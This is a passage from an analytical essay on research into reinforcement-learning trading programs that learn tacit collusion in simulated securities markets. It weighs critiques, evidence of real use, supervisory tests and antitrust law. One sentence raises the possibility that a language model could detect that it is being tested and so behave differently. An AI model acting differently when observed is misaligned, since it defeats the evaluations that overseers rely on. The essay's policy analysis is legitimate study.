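The trading programs are also slow to converge. The sessions of Dou and colleagues took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one period per second during US stock market hours, that is about three to 8,500 years. Faster trading would not solve the problem, because every period needs a new asset whose payoff then becomes known. A firm that traded 1,000 expiring contracts a day would need almost 80 years to complete even 20 million periods.

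Hao Yang, who discussed the study by Dou and colleagues in 2025, asked whether anyone trains a trading program for as long as the study did, and whether there are enough observations to do so. He also noted that market conditions probably vary widely between episodes. For example, a program trained at a noise trading risk of 0.1 reacts to an unexpected order of about 2.8 units. If the risk later rose to 2.8, then in about one period in six, noise alone would produce an order that large in the direction of the news.

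Dou and colleagues agree that training in a live market is impractical, but they note that hedge funds often train programs in simulated markets first, much as developers train self-driving cars on virtual roads. Computing time is no obstacle, since an experiment of 1,000 sessions takes at most six hours on their 400 processor cores.

Using a simulator solves the problem of time, but it weakens the case for over-pruning. A firm can then replay the same period with different orders and update its estimates for all of them. Updating this way removed over-pruning in Tran and Yu's experiments. Dou and colleagues object that methods based on a model of the market go wrong if the model is wrong, but a firm that uses a simulator already relies on such a model.

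### When separately trained programs meet

A simulator also needs simulated rivals. If a firm uses recorded orders, its program can't learn to expect punishment from rivals, because the recorded orders stay the same whatever the program does. If the firm uses copies of its own program, the copies can learn to restrain each other, but in the real market the program will meet other firms' programs, which trained with different partners. In the simulations of Dou and colleagues, by contrast, each program trades with the same programs it trained with.

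An example shows what could go wrong in a low-noise market. Suppose programs A and B each learned to trade alongside a copy of themselves, with A ordering 140 units and B ordering 150. For an asset worth 2, the price was 1.56 when A traded with its copy and 1.60 when B traded with its copy. When A and B first trade with each other, the price is 1.58. That is the price A would get if its copy ordered ten units too many, so A trades more aggressively in the next period.

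The outcome depends on how strongly A reacts. If A raises its order by 5%, to 147 units, the price is still slightly below the one B normally faces, so B does nothing and most of the restraint remains. If A raises its order to the competitive level of 167, the price rises to 1.63, B reacts in the same way, and both trade competitively until they learn something new. The average reactions that Dou and colleagues report fit either kind of program.

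Over-pruning should persist more easily when programs trade against each other for the first time. A program that has learned to avoid large orders will avoid them whoever its rival is, so two firms' programs could make the same error even if they had never trained together.

Luo and colleagues designed a way to study such meetings among price-setting programs. They give the programs ready-made strategies, such as competitive, naively cooperative or robustly collusive ones, and limit what the programs can do once they meet. A similar experiment with trading programs would test the simulator argument directly.

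### Assets whose value every speculator knows

In Dou and colleagues' simulations, research teams predict an asset's value and are always right. In practice, two teams rarely make the same prediction, and the difference affects what a trading program can learn from the price.

If a program orders 146 units per unit of news, an error in its estimate of 2% of the standard deviation of asset values changes its order by about 2.9 units, as large as the smallest shock that set off punishment. With errors of 10%, the order varies by about 15 units, which would be enough to move the low-noise market into the middle of the U-shaped curve. In his 2026 paper for the European Central Bank's forum, Goldstein says that the programs reach a collusive outcome when noise is low and when it is high, "but not in the middle".

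Price triggers also depend on noise trading being very low. In the low-noise market, the noise traders' typical order is less than a thousandth of a program's average order. Triggers stop being the main mechanism once the noise traders' typical order reaches about 2.4% of a program's average order. Dou and colleagues have not estimated where any real market lies on this scale. They call their study a proof of concept and leave a model based on market data to future work.

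The short life of the assets also matters, because a program can tell that the last price was too high only if it learns what the asset was worth. An option's worth is known on the day it expires, but the value of a company's shares may stay uncertain for years.

Learning errors may depend less on this setting. Yang pointed to other simulations in which Q-learning programs prefer safe choices when outcomes are noisy. The programs in Colliard et al. (2025) act as market makers and, in Yang's summary, do not undercut each other's prices, which hurts other traders. In Yang's own simulation, speculators attack a currency less often and so avoid setting off a crisis, which may help other traders.

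### Whether this is just how markets work

In his August 2025 Bloomberg column, Brown counted 322 uses of "collusion" and its variants in the study's 44 pages, and objected to the word because the study rules out any agreement. According to the column's headline, the paper describes "just how markets work".

This is a fair point about the everyday meaning of the word, but the headline is about behavior, and the simulations partly contradict it. The competitive benchmark already includes the restraint that informed traders normally show because their own orders move the price. Δ measures only the restraint beyond that. In the low-noise market, this extra restraint vanished when the programs could no longer see the last price, so ordinary caution about price impact cannot explain it. In the high-noise market, each program could have earned more by ordering more, and a well-run trading firm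 would not intend to miss that profit.

Brown's headline could still be right in another sense, because human traders may also hold back together. Dou and colleagues cite research from the 1990s on Nasdaq dealers, who avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar. If human traders who share the same news already hold back, replacing them with programs would change prices less than a comparison with perfect competition suggests. To measure what AI adds, researchers would have to compare the programs with the people they replace, which they can't do with these simulations because they include no people.

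### Whether programs behave the same outside the laboratory

People may act differently in an experiment than they do at work. Goldstein argues that this concern is unlikely to arise with AI agents, "as they do not know the difference between the two", and that the results are therefore quite credible for real markets. In his slides for the same forum, he more cautiously describes such experiments as "less subject to external validity concerns".

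He is right about one source of error. A table of estimated profits gives the same order for the same state in an experiment and in a real market. But a language model that reads a description of its task might be able to detect that it is in an experiment, so his argument does not cover every kind of trading program.

But an experiment can also mislead because its setting differs from the real one, and using programs instead of people doesn't solve that problem. In the low-noise market alone, changing how fast the programs' exploration faded removed more than half of their extra profit, and hiding the last price from them removed practically all of it. Even if a program always behaves the same way in the same conditions, we learn little from it about a market with different conditions, so the softer wording on the slides is easier to defend.

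### What is known about actual use

As of late 2026, there is little public evidence of reinforcement learning in trading. The clearest example that Dou and colleagues give is a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning and was approved by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. An order type is a service for carrying out customers' orders, so this example does not show that speculators use such programs to trade on private information. Dou and colleagues also say that large digital platforms have begun to offer trading bots based on reinforcement learning and that leading hedge funds increasingly use AI.

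"AI" covers more than reinforcement learning, however. Wharton cites a 2024 report by US Senate committee staff, which found that hedge funds increasingly rely on AI to inform or make trading decisions. A fund that uses a language model to read company reports would fit that description even if a person placed every order. In their March 2025 draft, Dou and colleagues acknowledge that current programs may not rely only on Q-learning. Colliard et al. refer to the "possibility" of self-learning programs in securities trading, and Goldstein wrote in 2026 of their "likely deployment".

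The March 2025 draft also reports, without giving supporting data, a stronger claim by former SEC chair Gary Gensler that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input.

### Why market data cannot settle the question

Goldstein says that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. Ordinary market data show prices and trades, but usually not whose program sent an order. Shop prices are easier to study. The March 2025 draft cites a study of German petrol stations, where each station posts its own prices and researchers can follow them over time.

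Even with the traders' names, restraint would be hard to recognise. Two restrained programs together order more than one informed trader would, but less than two competing traders would. An analyst who did not know how many traders had the news, or how precise it was, could easily mistake the programs' orders for those of a market with less information.

Carissimo (2025) proposes distinguishing collusive pricing algorithms from competitive ones by the patterns in their prices. In a securities market, such a test would also have to separate those patterns from the effects of news and noise trading.

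### Tests that could settle it

Access to the trading programs would help supervisors much more than better market data would. A supervisor could copy a program that a firm already uses, change only the last price it sees, and check whether its next order changes. This is simple if the program uses a table, because the supervisor can read the preferred order in every state, but with a neural network the supervisor would have to try many states.

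The supervisor would also need copies of the rivals' programs to find out whether a reaction protects high profits. The supervisor could then force one copy to trade aggressively for a period, as in the deviation tests, and see whether the others' response makes the aggressive trading unprofitable. The shocks would have to be large compared with the noise, unlike those in the high-noise experiment.

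Over-pruning calls for a different test, of whether a larger order would have earned more, because programs that over-prune don't react to each other. In the high-noise example, an order of 167 units earns 2.8 more than one of 140. Because of the noise, a firm that tried the two orders in separate trades would need about 900 trades of each to detect the difference. If it replayed the same trades with both orders, so that the noise was the same, it would need only about 14.

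A positive result would still have to be compared with results from programs trained differently, or from human traders, before it could be attributed to a particular way of learning. But it would come from programs that trade in the real market, so it would not depend on whether simulations resemble that market.

### Laws that look for an agreement

If such tests did find coordination, existing law might not forbid it. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain competition, applies to financial markets alongside securities law. Dou and colleagues explain that enforcers look for communication or shared intent, because past cases and experiments suggest that people struggle to sustain collusion without communicating. Programs that learn restraint from their own profits don't exchange messages that could serve as evidence, and their owners may not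 know what the programs have learned.

Existing law applies more readily when several firms get their program from the same supplier. Lawyers call it a hub-and-spoke conspiracy when a supplier helps its customers coordinate, and Dou and colleagues warn in their March 2025 draft that traders who build on the same AI models could end up in a similar position. But buying the same software is not by itself an agreement.

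Goldstein suggests that regulators may need to stop relying on evidence of communication or intent when the traders are programs. A rule based on behavior would have to specify which behavior it forbids. A ban on punishment schemes would cover price triggers but miss over-pruning, which involves no punishment. To enforce a ban on trading less than a competitive trader would, a court would need to know how much such a trader would have traded, which depends on private information and on how many traders have it.

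Regulators could also restrict the programs directly, for example by limiting their memory. Dou and colleagues warn that limits on memory or complexity might deter price triggers but make over-pruning worse. Their results support only part of this warning. In the low-noise market, the programs competed when they could no longer see the last price, and in the high-noise market they hardly used that price. Limits that made the programs learn less accurately would be riskier, because larger learning errors raise Δ in the high-noise market.
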